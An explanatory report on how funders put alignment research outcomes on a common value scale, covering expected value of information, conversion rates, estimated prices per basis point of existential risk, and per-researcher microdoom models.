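# Putting a common value scale on the outcomes of alignment research

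## What it takes to put research results on one scale

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and how to notice when they do not. Some researchers examine a model's internal computations to learn how it reaches its answers. Others build tests for deception or sabotage, or write theory about systems more capable than their overseers. Many funders of this work want to lower existential risk, the probability of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its future's potential value.

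Funders have to choose between projects with very different results, such as a proof, a dataset and a training course for students. Since 2021, some funders and researchers have tried to express such results in a single unit. Most of these attempts use expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with a one in ten chance of doing 50 units of good, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 5 units. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty is that an agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected value.

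### From a finding to a value

Suppose a team shows that a popular method for detecting deception in AI models misses a third of the cases the team planted. The paper can affect existential risk only indirectly. Someone at an AI company has to read it and trust the method less. The company then has to act differently, perhaps by adding a second check before it releases a model. That check has to lower the chance of a catastrophe, and the reduction has to be worth something.

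The finding's value is the product of the numbers assigned to each step in the chain, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company believes the result, a 20% chance that it then changes its plans, and the second check would cut existential risk by 2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The finding is then worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.2 basis points.

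*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review that the donor-advice group SoGive commissioned, describes this step-by-step method and recommends it only with a "maybe". The probabilities are the estimator's own beliefs, which other people may not share. An estimator who pushes the exercise far enough may also stop trusting those beliefs.

A finding can be correct and surprising without changing any decision. *A general treatment of the moral value of information* concludes that the value of any study is proportional to the chance that someone acts better because of it, so a study that would change nobody's actions has no value.

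### The value of information

Statistical decision theory has a formula for this idea, which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularised in the 1960s. Health economists have since taken it up as a way to judge whether another drug trial would repay its cost. The quantity it gives is the expected value of sample information, or EVSI. In the notation of this report it is

$$\text{EVSI} = E_y\left[\max_a E(V \mid a, y)\right] - \max_a E(V \mid a)$$

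Here *a* is an action, *y* is a result that the study might produce, and *V* is the value of what follows. The second term is the expected value of the best action given present knowledge. To calculate the first term, the analyst finds the best action given each possible result, then averages the values of those actions, weighted by the probability of each result. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (Heath, Kunst and colleagues, 2019) gives the same formula for medical treatments and subtracts the cost of the study to get its net benefit.

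To see how the formula works, suppose a funder can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. Programme A trains new safety researchers, and the funder is confident that it would cut existential risk by 4 basis points. Programme B would develop a new method for detecting deception. The funder thinks the method has a 30% chance of working, in which case it would cut the risk by 10 basis points, and otherwise it would have no effect. B's expected value is 3 basis points, so on present knowledge the funder picks A.

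Before committing, the funder could pay for an experiment on the new method. One design gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the method works. A cheaper design is right 60% of the time.

| Experiment | Result | Chance of this result | Expected value of B after it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate | Pass | 0.38 | 6.3 | B |
| 80% accurate | Fail | 0.62 | 1.0 | A (4) |
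| 60% accurate | Pass | 0.46 | 3.9 | A (4) |
| 60% accurate | Fail | 0.54 | 2.2 | A (4) |

With the 80% experiment, the funder switches to B after a pass and stays with A after a fail. The average over both results is 0.38 × 6.32 + 0.62 × 4 = 4.88, against 4 without the experiment, so the experiment is worth 0.88 basis points. This equals the chance of a switch, 0.38, times the gain from switching, 2.32. The 60% experiment is worth nothing because, although a pass would raise the funder's confidence in the method from 30% to 39%, B would still fall just short of A.

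A perfect experiment would be worth 1.8 basis points, since the funder would get 10 in three cases out of ten and 4 in the rest. No experiment on this question can be worth more, because new information is never worth more than perfect information, as *Value of Information* (2017) explains.

What a study measures matters as much as how accurate it is. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), which proposes rules for organisations that fund trials of AI tools, discusses trial runs in which staff can observe a tool's errors but not the value it produces. Such a run has zero EVSI about the tool's value, though an organisation may still pay for it to learn about risk.

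The value of a result also depends on how much was already known. In *The Moral Value of Information*, the philosopher Amanda Askell points out that two people can both put a probability at 50% while one has a great deal of evidence and the other almost none. The second person's estimate has low "resilience", meaning that new evidence would easily change it. A study of a poorly understood option is therefore more likely to change a choice. This favours alignment research, where most estimates rest on little evidence.

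One objection is that much good research serves no particular decision. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, allow for this in public health. Where a model only estimates a quantity, they measure the value of new data by how much it would reduce the variance of the estimate. This measures learning, but it gives no way to compare a more precise estimate of one quantity with a more precise estimate of another. For theoretical alignment work, the better reply is probably that the actions in the formula can include other researchers' choices about what to study next. This requires more guesses about a longer chain of effects, but the work no longer counts as worthless merely because no company will act on it this year.

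Heath and colleagues report that analysts have rarely used EVSI in practice, even in medicine. Part of the reason was computing time, which the newer methods in their study cut from weeks to minutes or hours. Alignment lacks something more basic, which is a model to start from. Health economists have models that turn a drug's effects into costs and healthy years, but nobody has an accepted model that turns the accuracy of a deception detector into a probability of catastrophe.

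### Zero, unit and ratio

The formula takes a maximum over actions, so *V* must be in the same unit for all of them. The values in the example had already been converted. Programme A directly produces researchers, say eight of them, and is worth 4 basis points on the assumption that each one cuts the risk by half a basis point. That half basis point per researcher is a conversion rate, the number of units of one good judged equal to one unit of another. If the rate is a quarter of a basis point instead, A is worth 2 and B, at 3, becomes the better choice. The value of the 80% experiment also falls, from 0.88 to 0.64, and the experiment now serves to keep the funder from spending money on a method that fails.

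Changing the ratios between values can alter their ranking, but changing only the unit cannot, because it multiplies every value by the same positive constant. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms make a basis point. In microdooms, the original programmes are worth 400 and 300 and the better experiment is worth 88, each 100 times its value in basis points.

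A scale also needs a zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a traveller who ranks Amsterdam lowest, Cardiff highest and Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Scores of 0, 0.75 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff describe these preferences, and so do scores of 1, 4 and 5. Cardiff is five times as good as Amsterdam on the second scale, but on the first the ratio is undefined because Amsterdam scores 0. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between cities stay the same. People who value grants usually set the zero at the world without the grant. Each project's value is then a gap between two outcomes, so it makes sense to call one project twice as good as another.

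Bangkok's position on the scale comes from a choice between gambles. The traveller is indifferent between going there for certain and taking a lottery with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. A funder could set the ratio between the values of two research results in the same way, by asking what chance of getting the more valuable result would be as good as getting the other for certain.

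Scores that only rank results cannot be used to compare projects by their averages. Suppose one project is equally likely to produce a result scored 2 or 4, and another a result scored 0 or 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if a higher score means only a better result, an assessor could replace the 5 with a 10 without changing the ranking, and the second project's average would rise to 5. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* rejects checklist scoring of charities on similar grounds, since a project with twice the score need not do twice the good.

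### Inputs, intermediate results and outcomes

Units can measure different points along the chain from inputs to outcomes. Input units count resources, such as money or years of work by researchers of a given quality. Intermediate units count what the research produces, such as papers, insights or changes in policy. Outcome units count what people ultimately care about, such as the level of risk, lives, or the value of the whole future. Inputs are the easiest to count, but a year of research may achieve nothing. Outcomes matter most but are harder to count, since nobody can observe a basis point of existential risk.

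*Thresholds* favours intermediate units as a workable compromise but concedes that they postpone the difficulty. A funder who has to weigh research insights against hours of mentoring still needs either to judge their relative worth directly or to estimate how much each affects risk.

Outcome units are not interchangeable either. *Better Futures*, an essay series from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, distinguishes surviving (avoiding catastrophes such as extinction) from flourishing (improving the future if humanity avoids them). A project that makes a surviving civilisation somewhat better scores zero in basis points of risk reduction but may score highly on a scale that measures the value of the future.

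Dollars are especially confusing because they can be an input or a measure of benefit. *What does one dollar of value mean?* therefore asks writers to explain what they mean. *Thresholds* gives the example of good headphones, which bring their owner at least $6,000 of benefit, though an excellent pair costs under $500. Someone who pays $6,000 because the headphones are "worth" it has confused their value with the price a sensible buyer should pay.

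Researchers also need to state whether an estimate, in any unit, is of average or marginal value. Average value is the total value of the work so far divided by its amount, while marginal value is the value of the next unit of work. Suppose 500 researchers would have a 7% chance of averting a disaster and 1,000 would have a 10% chance. The 1,000 researchers add an average of 0.01 percentage points each to that chance, but the second 500 add only 0.006 each. A reader commenting on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* made this correction to an estimate made by dividing the field's whole effect by its headcount.

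Counterfactual value is the difference between what happens with a contribution and what would have happened without it. A person who takes a job adds little if an equally good candidate would have taken it instead. The choice of comparison can matter even for a single researcher. Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on priorities for donors concerned with the long-term future, separates the value of an established researcher's work from the value of persuading someone new to join the field, because new entrants tend to add much less than the average.

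### Three problems, and why people try anyway

The first problem is that conversion rates can be arbitrary. British institutions openly rely on one from health economics. Jackson and colleagues calculate a policy's net benefit as λY − C, where Y is the health gained, C is the cost and λ is the sum a decision-maker will pay for one unit of health. NICE, the body that judges whether medicines are worth their cost to the health service in England, now sets λ at £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year (roughly a year in full health). The previous range was £20,000 to £30,000. A treatment that costs £60,000 and yields two such years has a net benefit of −£10,000 at the bottom of the current range and £10,000 at the top. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* gives ministers limited power to set this threshold, so the rate is a policy choice as well as a finding. Alignment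 research has neither an agreed rate nor an institution with the authority to pick one.

Double counting means crediting the same benefit to more than one contributor or stage and then adding up the credits. If a discovery is worth one basis point, and the researcher, the researcher's mentor and the funder who paid them both each claim all of it, the credits add up to three basis points.

Sign uncertainty is doubt about whether a piece of work does good or harm on balance. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) cannot capture this doubt, because it assumes a single decision-maker who can ignore an unhelpful result, so it is never negative. But a published finding also reaches other people, who may use it to build more dangerous systems sooner.

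People keep making these estimates because they have to choose. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026) began with a first-year university student deciding between a career in safety research and one in business with large donations to charity. The two could not be compared without a common unit, so the student converted the research career into an equivalent sum of donations. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person must be able to rank very different goods, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty (the Stanford Encyclopedia's example). But anyone with money for only one of them ranks them in practice by spending it.

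The implied rate is often easy to work out. If the funder in the example picks A's eight researchers over B's expected 3 basis points, and cares only about reducing risk, the choice makes sense only if a researcher is worth at least 0.375 basis points. Suppose that a month later the same funder turns down a course that would train ten similar researchers and spends the money on a project expected to cut the risk by 2 basis points. That choice makes sense only if a researcher is worth at most 0.2 basis points. Both grants may have looked reasonable at the time, but no single conversion rate justifies both, and the funder is unlikely to notice until someone writes the rates down.

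## The price of a basis point of existential risk

If a project is estimated to cut existential risk by a fifth of a basis point, a funder still needs a price per basis point to decide whether to pay for it. In November 2021, Linch Zhang posted a question about this price on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Zhang asked how many dollars they would trade off against a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe, which is one basis point.

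A price like this can rule out whole fields of work. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids at about one in a million this century, or a hundredth of a basis point. At $100 million per basis point, removing that risk completely would be worth $1 million, so a $50 million telescope programme would be a bad buy for someone who cares only about existential risk. Ord puts the risk from climate change at one in a thousand, or ten basis points, so removing it all would be worth $1 billion.

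### The answers and how people reached them

People quote a range of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, but Zhang would probably refuse to pay the top of that range. At about $100 million per basis point, Zhang would fund a project if the estimate behind it was solid. At $300 million, Zhang leaned towards funding it if the opportunity was time-sensitive. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned against funding it, though early research into such projects still seemed worthwhile. Far above $10 billion, Zhang would not fund it.

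Zhang started from a single project that funders had become willing to support over a few years without learning much new about it. Zhang inferred that it was close to the threshold for funding, then adjusted for personal optimism about the project and about how much money donors would have in future. Zhang declined to name the project, so nobody else can check the calculation.

Several other people replied with prices. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote for SoGive, lists some of them. A respondent writing as Khorton based a price on the people now alive. If charities can save a life for about $5,000, and an existential catastrophe would kill 7 billion people, then a basis point is worth 0.0001 × 7 billion × $5,000 = $3.5 billion.

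Sempere's own answer at the time was at least $70 billion. It came from a formula that values a population of constant size by multiplying the number of people by what one would pay for each of them, then dividing by an annual discount rate. With 7 billion people, $5,000 and a rate of 5%, the result is twenty times Khorton's price, because dividing by 5% multiplies by twenty. But the formula applies the $5,000 to each person every year, whereas Khorton's $5,000 was the price of a whole life. Part of the gap between the two answers comes from this difference, and the rest from counting future people.

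Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, produced a much higher figure than Zhang's. Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, had said in an interview that one of its estimates came to $200 trillion per world saved, which is $20 billion per basis point. The estimate was for research into faster responses to new diseases. Cotra called it conservative and thought work on AI was probably more cost-effective. With 8 billion people alive, the estimate comes to $25,000 per present life, five times what Khorton assumed a charity would need, so a donor who ignored future generations would do better to buy bed nets.

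Another respondent worked backwards from the conclusion, a method they called wrong. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, had said that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, were probably 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a comparable fund for global health. The respondent took the cost of saving a life through global health as $4,250. A basis point of extinction risk is equivalent to 800,000 of 8 billion lives, which would cost $3.4 billion to save at that rate. Dividing by Todd's multipliers of 100 and 10 gives $34 million and $340 million. These figures restate Todd's judgement in different units, so they are not evidence that the fund is cost-effective.

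A better method was to estimate how much existential risk would rise if money were lost. One respondent guessed that the risk over the next century was 10%, and would be 10.13% if the effective altruism community lost $2 billion of its roughly $50 billion. At that rate, a basis point costs $154 million. They also guessed that losing all $50 billion would raise the risk to 17%, or $71 million per basis point. The $154 million figure is the marginal price, so it is the one for a funder to use.

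Zach Stein-Perlman was comfortable saying that $50 million of well-chosen grants could reduce existential risk by a basis point, but would have refused to take $100 million away from existing work in exchange for the same reduction. Comparing these two answers led Stein-Perlman to a lower estimate of $25 million for well-chosen grants, or $50 million for typical ones. People asked what they could confidently achieve with a sum of money may give a cautious answer, and so overstate the price of a basis point.

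In September 2022 Zhang added a warning to the original post that the estimates were off the cuff and "very not robust". Zhang worried about information cascades, in which people copy one guess until the copies look like independent evidence. Zhang also now thought the true cost of averting a basis point was more likely to be above the estimates than below them, but preferred to keep the bar cautious because overspending seemed a worse mistake than underspending.

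The warning was justified. According to *Thresholds*, one unpublished set of estimates was made by working backwards from Zhang's figure. SoGive also collected the forum answers, including Zhang's guess, found a median of about $1 billion, and suggested the equivalent, £750 million, as a tentative standard for charities that reduce existential risk. A median can reduce the effect of individual errors, but only if the respondents were estimating the same thing.

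### Three questions behind one price

They were not. Sempere distinguishes three questions that a price per basis point might answer.

One way to set the price is to multiply the number of lives that removing a basis point of risk would save on average by the value of a life. Sempere suggests valuing each year of life at $50,000 to $100,000 or more, since many people would pay that much for an extra year if they had no cheaper option.

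Another question is what price would match the cost-effectiveness of the best global health charities. The calculation is the same, except that it uses the cost of saving a life, about $5,000, instead of the value of a life. Khorton answered this question, and Cotra in effect did too. It is the right question for a donor choosing between funding bed nets and reducing existential risk.

The last question is how cheaply a donor can buy a basis point with their budget. The answer depends on the projects available, not on the value of the future. Zhang and Stein-Perlman were answering this question, which is the relevant one when choosing between two projects that both reduce existential risk. Sempere suspects that confusing the questions has led people to overvalue such projects. On Khorton's figures, a grant that buys a basis point for $3 billion might beat global health and still waste most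 of the money, if another grant would buy one for $100 million.

The matching question also has no stable answer once future lives count. SoGive applied its own standard of £5,000 per life and got £4 billion per basis point for people alive today. When it included every being that might ever live, the price under its most generous estimate rose to £2.5 × 10<sup>55</sup>, far more than all the money in the world, which is perhaps £10<sup>14</sup>.

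### What governments would pay

Governments already put prices on small risks of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their own chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life. That $10 million is called the value of a statistical life, though it does not mean that anyone would sell their life for that amount. Economists estimate it from surveys or from behaviour, such as the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs.

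Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply this method to disasters in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They consider a ten-year American programme that includes vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion, with at most about $10 billion going to AI safety and governance. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume that the programme would cut the risk of one by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

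With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such an event. The programme would therefore save 0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million, or about 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, which gives $1.27 trillion. They then discount this by 7% a year for ten years, as if all the benefit arrived at the end, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even if future generations are given no weight.

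That makes one basis point worth about $65 billion to Americans alone. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, it is worth about $161 billion. Both figures are for a basis point of global catastrophe risk, though, and humanity might recover from some of the catastrophes that Shulman and Thornley count.

The weakest part of the argument is the size of the risk reduction, which Shulman and Thornley do not derive from the effects of the individual measures. Instead, they ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, or 10 basis points. They call this a low bar, and their own best guess is five times higher. On their cautious figures, the programme breaks even at about 6 basis points, so it has some margin.

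The calculation deliberately includes only present people. If a government gave overwhelming moral weight to the loss of all future generations, it could justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny cuts in risk, and voters would not accept this. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more on reducing risk than governments now do.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million per life, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than average annual output per person in the United States (about $85,000). Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the country gave up about 4% of its output to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

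Willingness to pay is only part of the calculation, since the money may not remove the risk. In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction at the end of a period. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times \tilde{V}$$

Here δ is the risk and η is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term is the value of the person's remaining life divided by current consumption. Jones first tries low values for all three (η = 0.01, δ = 1%, and a life worth 180 years of consumption), which gives 1.8% of income.

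The full model assumes that the risk is 1% without any spending, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that the danger arrives in ten years. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which Jones's August 2025 slides give as a cut from 1% to 0.75%. On these assumptions, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67%.

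Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. The risk varied from 0% to 2%, the removable share from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In 65% of runs it was at least 1%, and in 33% it was zero, mostly because the risk in those runs was small and hard to reduce. Giving some weight to a future generation as large as the present one raised the average to 18.4%.

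The 15.8% does not follow from the assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person, but cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones estimates that people would pay only 0.6 of a year's GDP to remove all of the removable risk. The error appears to come from mismatched units. The model measures income over a ten-year period but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes life look ten times as valuable relative to income as it should.

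With the cost and the benefit in the same unit, the best spending in the main case is zero. Spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person for a benefit worth $25,000, and even the first dollars return less than they cost. In the corrected model, the best spending rises to about 8% of GDP a year if the risk is 5%, which is one of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. If the risk stays at 1% but the next generation gets the weight that Jones gives it, the best spending is a little under 3%. The averages from the 10 million runs have the same fault, so they are also too high.

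At $10 million per life, reducing existential risk by one basis point is worth about $330 billion to 330 million Americans. US GDP is about $31 trillion, so paying a year's GDP for a reduction of 25 basis points comes to more than $1.2 trillion per basis point, over a thousand times Zhang's highest price. If alignment research could reduce the risk by even one basis point for $1 billion, the benefit to Americans would be worth about 330 times the cost.

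Jones's more modest claim therefore holds. The August slides describe $100 billion of spending as straightforward to justify, and that spending would pay for itself if it cut the risk by only about a third of a basis point. Writing for Stanford's business school, Dave Gilson (2026) reports a much larger minimum of 1% of GDP, or over $310 billion a year, which would need to cut the risk by about one basis point each year. Both reductions are plausible, but we cannot infer from the value of a statistical life that safety research would achieve either.

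*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, estimates what society would pay to be certain of avoiding disaster. In their model, advanced AI could raise economic growth to 30% a year. Even when the risk is estimated at only around 1%, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate it. This is another estimate of what survival is worth, but it doesn't show how much a given budget would reduce the risk.

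### A floor and a ceiling for funders

Sempere tries to derive upper and lower limits on the price of a basis point for donors choosing between projects on existential risk. The lower limit is all the money available divided by all the risk. Sempere estimates that funders concerned with existential risk have $3 billion to $15 billion, and that the risk over roughly the next century is 7% to 30%. The midpoints are $9 billion and 18.5%, or 1,850 basis points, which gives about $4.9 million per basis point. Sempere's simulation over the full ranges gives an average of $5.4 million.

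The idea is that spending all their money to remove all existential risk would be a good outcome for these funders, so they should "fund enthusiastically" any project that reduces that risk by a basis point for less than about $5.4 million.

This argument holds, and for a stronger reason than Sempere gives. If there are only 1,850 basis points of risk, funders with $9 billion can afford every one offered at $4.9 million or less, so they never have to refuse one to save money for another. Since nobody expects $9 billion to remove all the risk, the price they should accept is probably much higher. But the argument assumes that the funders act together, have no other use for the money, and can trust the estimates. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because the author of a project that looks like a bargain may have overestimated how much risk it would remove.

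Sempere sets an upper limit on the price by imagining the largest effort humanity could make. This "mega Manhattan project" employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and lowers the risk from 100% to zero. A project near the middle of these ranges, with 32 million people paid $63,000 a year for 16 years, costs about $32 trillion, or about $3 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points. Sempere would refuse to fund anything that costs more per basis point.

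The arithmetic is again correct, although it mixes a mean ($5.4 million) with a median ($3 billion). The medians are $4.2 million and $3.2 billion, and the means are $5.4 million and $6.6 billion.

The reasoning for the upper limit is weaker than for the lower limit. Dividing by 10,000 assumes that catastrophe is certain without the project. If the risk is 15%, the same $32 trillion buys only 1,500 basis points, at about $21 billion each, and the world might still be right to pay. The calculation also gives an average price, but the last few basis points of any large effort are likely to cost far more. Sempere concedes that a limit for humanity as a whole does not strictly apply to a small donor, but defends the figure as a warning sign of gross inefficiency.

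Sempere's rule is a reasonable warning sign for private donors, but it would mislead a government. Shulman and Thornley's programme costs $40 billion per basis point on their cautious estimate and $8 billion on their best guess. It fails Sempere's rule at either price but passes a standard cost-benefit test at both. A private donor with a few billion dollars must look for the cheapest basis points, whereas a government can afford anything worth more to its citizens than it costs.

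$3 billion is more than 500 times $5.4 million, and most real proposals probably fall between the two. To narrow this range, Sempere also estimates a price from the size of the AI safety community, with a median of about $27 million.

### Why a basis point has no fixed value

A basis point is a change in the chance of reaching the future, so its value depends on how long that future is likely to last. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines this with a simple model that Ord devised. Each century of human existence has the same value *v*. In each century there is the same risk *r* of extinction, after which there is no further value. The expected value of the future is then

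$$V = v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

Every term includes a factor of (1 − *r*) for surviving the present century. Without that factor, the sum is *v*/*r*, the value of the future to people who have survived this century. An action that cuts this century's risk by *d*, and doesn't change later risks, raises the chance of getting *v*/*r* by *d*, so it is worth *d* × *v*/*r*. Sempere's $70 billion came from a formula of the same form, with an annual discount rate in place of *r*.

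If the risk is 20% per century, *v*/*r* is 5*v* and a basis point is worth 0.0005 of a century. If the risk is 1% per century, *v*/*r* is 100*v* and a basis point is worth 0.01 of a century, twenty times as much. Someone who thinks the risk is high in every century should therefore value a basis point less than an optimist does, because on that view a civilisation saved today would probably perish soon anyway.

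By contrast, the value of a proportional cut doesn't depend on the starting risk. Halving this century's risk is worth half of *v*, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. If halving a large risk is as hard as halving a small one, pessimists can buy more basis points for the same money, but each is worth proportionately less, so the two effects cancel. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only *v*, the value of one extra century, which is Thorstad's main objection to claims that such work has astronomical value.

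If later centuries are better than this one, a basis point is worth more, but its value also depends more strongly on the level of risk. Suppose the second century is worth twice the first, the third three times, and so on. A basis point is then worth 0.0025*v* at a risk of 20% and *v* at 1%, a ratio of 400 instead of 20.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows how much this can matter for a real estimate. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by a relative 1%, which is 2 basis points if the risk is 2% per century. Assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years with a population of 10 billion, they estimated that the spending could save a year of life for as little as 12.5 cents. Thorstad added the assumptions that total existential risk is 20% in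 every century and that the spending affects only the present one. The same 2 basis points then cost $250 per year of life, 2,000 times as much. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

Thorstad also criticises a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who multiplied 10<sup>16</sup> possible future lives by a risk reduction of one in 100 million and got 100 million lives. The calculation is valid only if the reduction applies to the total risk over the billion years Bostrom imagines. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to keep existential risk below about two in a million in every century. People alive today have little control over the risk in most of those centuries.

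The obvious reply is that the risk may not stay the same. Under what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, humanity is passing through a dangerous period, and if it survives, the risk will fall to a low level and stay there. The table shows what one basis point this century is worth under different assumptions. The last column assumes 10 billion people live in each century.

| Risk per century | Value of a basis point | Equivalent in lives |
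|---|---|---|
| 20% forever | 0.0005*v* | 5 million |
| 1% forever | 0.01*v* | 100 million |
| 20% for 20 centuries, then 0.1% | 0.0019*v* | 19 million |
| 20% for 5 centuries, then 0.1% | 0.041*v* | 410 million |
| 20% this century, then 0.1% | 0.1*v* | 1 billion |

If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, its end adds little to the value of reducing risk by a basis point, since humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving that long. A basis point is worth much more than it is under constant risk only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low.

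Thorstad doubts that this will happen. But *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI is a good candidate for a risk that passes. Nuclear war can happen in any year that the weapons exist, but if humanity survives the arrival of AI far more capable than humans, that danger may not return. Such an AI might also suppress the other risks if it had good aims. On the second point, Thorstad answers that removing some risks is not enough if others persist, and that the protection would have to be permanent. The Forum reply accepts this but still gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

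Even a small chance of this can raise the expected value greatly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. The probability-weighted average of 1,000*v* and 5*v* is 104.5*v*, so a basis point is worth about twenty times as much as it would be if the risk were sure to stay at 20%. In a comment on the forum, Thorstad grants that on many assumptions even a one in a million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis gives existential risk reduction astronomical value.

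The same averaging applies when people are unsure how large a constant risk is. The Stern Review on climate change assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which implies less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the risk was at least ten times lower. Someone who finds annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely should put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at about 18%, almost all of it from the lower figure.

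Thorstad's stronger point may be that the risk is only one of several uncertain inputs. His 2023 paper notes that birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries. If current trends continue, demographers project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Reducing the risk by a basis point would then save at most about 3 million lives, however safe later centuries were. New technology or digital minds could overturn that projection, but a donor who relies on them adds another uncertain assumption to the calculation.

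These disagreements do not affect the choice between two alignment projects that both reduce only this century's risk. Changing *v*/*r* rescales both projects' values equally, so the one that buys more basis points per dollar is better on any view of the future. But the disagreements do matter to a donor comparing either project with global health. If the best health charities save a life for $5,000, a donor could pay up to $25 billion for a basis point in the first row of the table, or $5 trillion in the last, and still do as much good per dollar as those charities.

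## Dividing the field's effect among its researchers

A funder can use a price per basis point to decide how much to pay for a reduction in risk, but not to estimate how large a reduction one more researcher would bring. One way to estimate that is to guess how much all AI safety work combined lowers existential risk, then assign one person a share. If 1,000 researchers together lower the risk by one percentage point, an equal share is a tenth of a basis point, or 10 microdooms.

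Sempere prefers this top-down method in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. Following one researcher's work step by step means multiplying several small probabilities, and the result is too small to picture, while the whole community's effect is large enough for people to have some intuition about it.

### Jurkovic's microdoom models

In 2023 Nikola Jurkovic published three models of this kind, warning that they were "extremely naive and simple" and assumed an existential risk from AI above 20%.

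In the logarithmic model, each new worker helps less than the one before. Jurkovic assumed a current workforce of 350, an ideal workforce of 100,000, and a 20-point fall in risk at the ideal size. One more career then averts 49 microdooms. Jurkovic describes the curve only in words, but a simple version of it is

$$R(N) = 0.20 \times \frac{\ln N}{\ln 100{,}000}$$

where *N* is the number of workers and *R* is the reduction in risk. Going from 350 workers to 351 adds

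$$0.20 \times \frac{\ln(351/350)}{\ln 100{,}000} = 0.0000496$$

or 49.6 microdooms. If the curve starts from no workers instead of one, the answer is 49.4. Either version fits the published figure.

The result depends heavily on the headcount. By September 2025 the field had about 1,100 people, for which the formula gives 16 microdooms. The next researcher is worth a third as much because the field is three times as large, even if the work is the same.

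If each of the 350 workers claimed 49 microdooms, their claims would add up to about 1.7 percentage points, but in the model they remove 10.2 points together. Most of the difference comes from the early workers. Growing from one worker to ten removes 4 points, growing from ten to 100 removes another 4, and the last 250 workers remove only 2.2. A funder deciding whether to hire researcher number 351 should therefore use the marginal value of 49 microdooms, and the 10.2 points should be used only to estimate what the world would lose if the whole field closed.

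Jurkovic's Pareto model divides the total unequally. A Pareto distribution describes quantities, such as wealth, of which a few people hold most. Jurkovic assumed that the 350 workers remove 10 points between them and that 10% of them account for 90% of the effect. The median worker then averts 31 microdooms and the worker at the 90th percentile averts 269, but the mean is 286, because a few people at the top raise it so much. (The published percentiles do not quite fit the assumption, since they leave the bottom 90% of workers with about 15% of the effect instead of 10%.)

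The field removes about 10 points in both models. The mean of 286 is higher than the logarithmic model's 49 because 286 is an average value and 49 is a marginal one. If the logarithmic curve is right, someone who used the average to decide whether to join the field would overestimate their effect almost sixfold.

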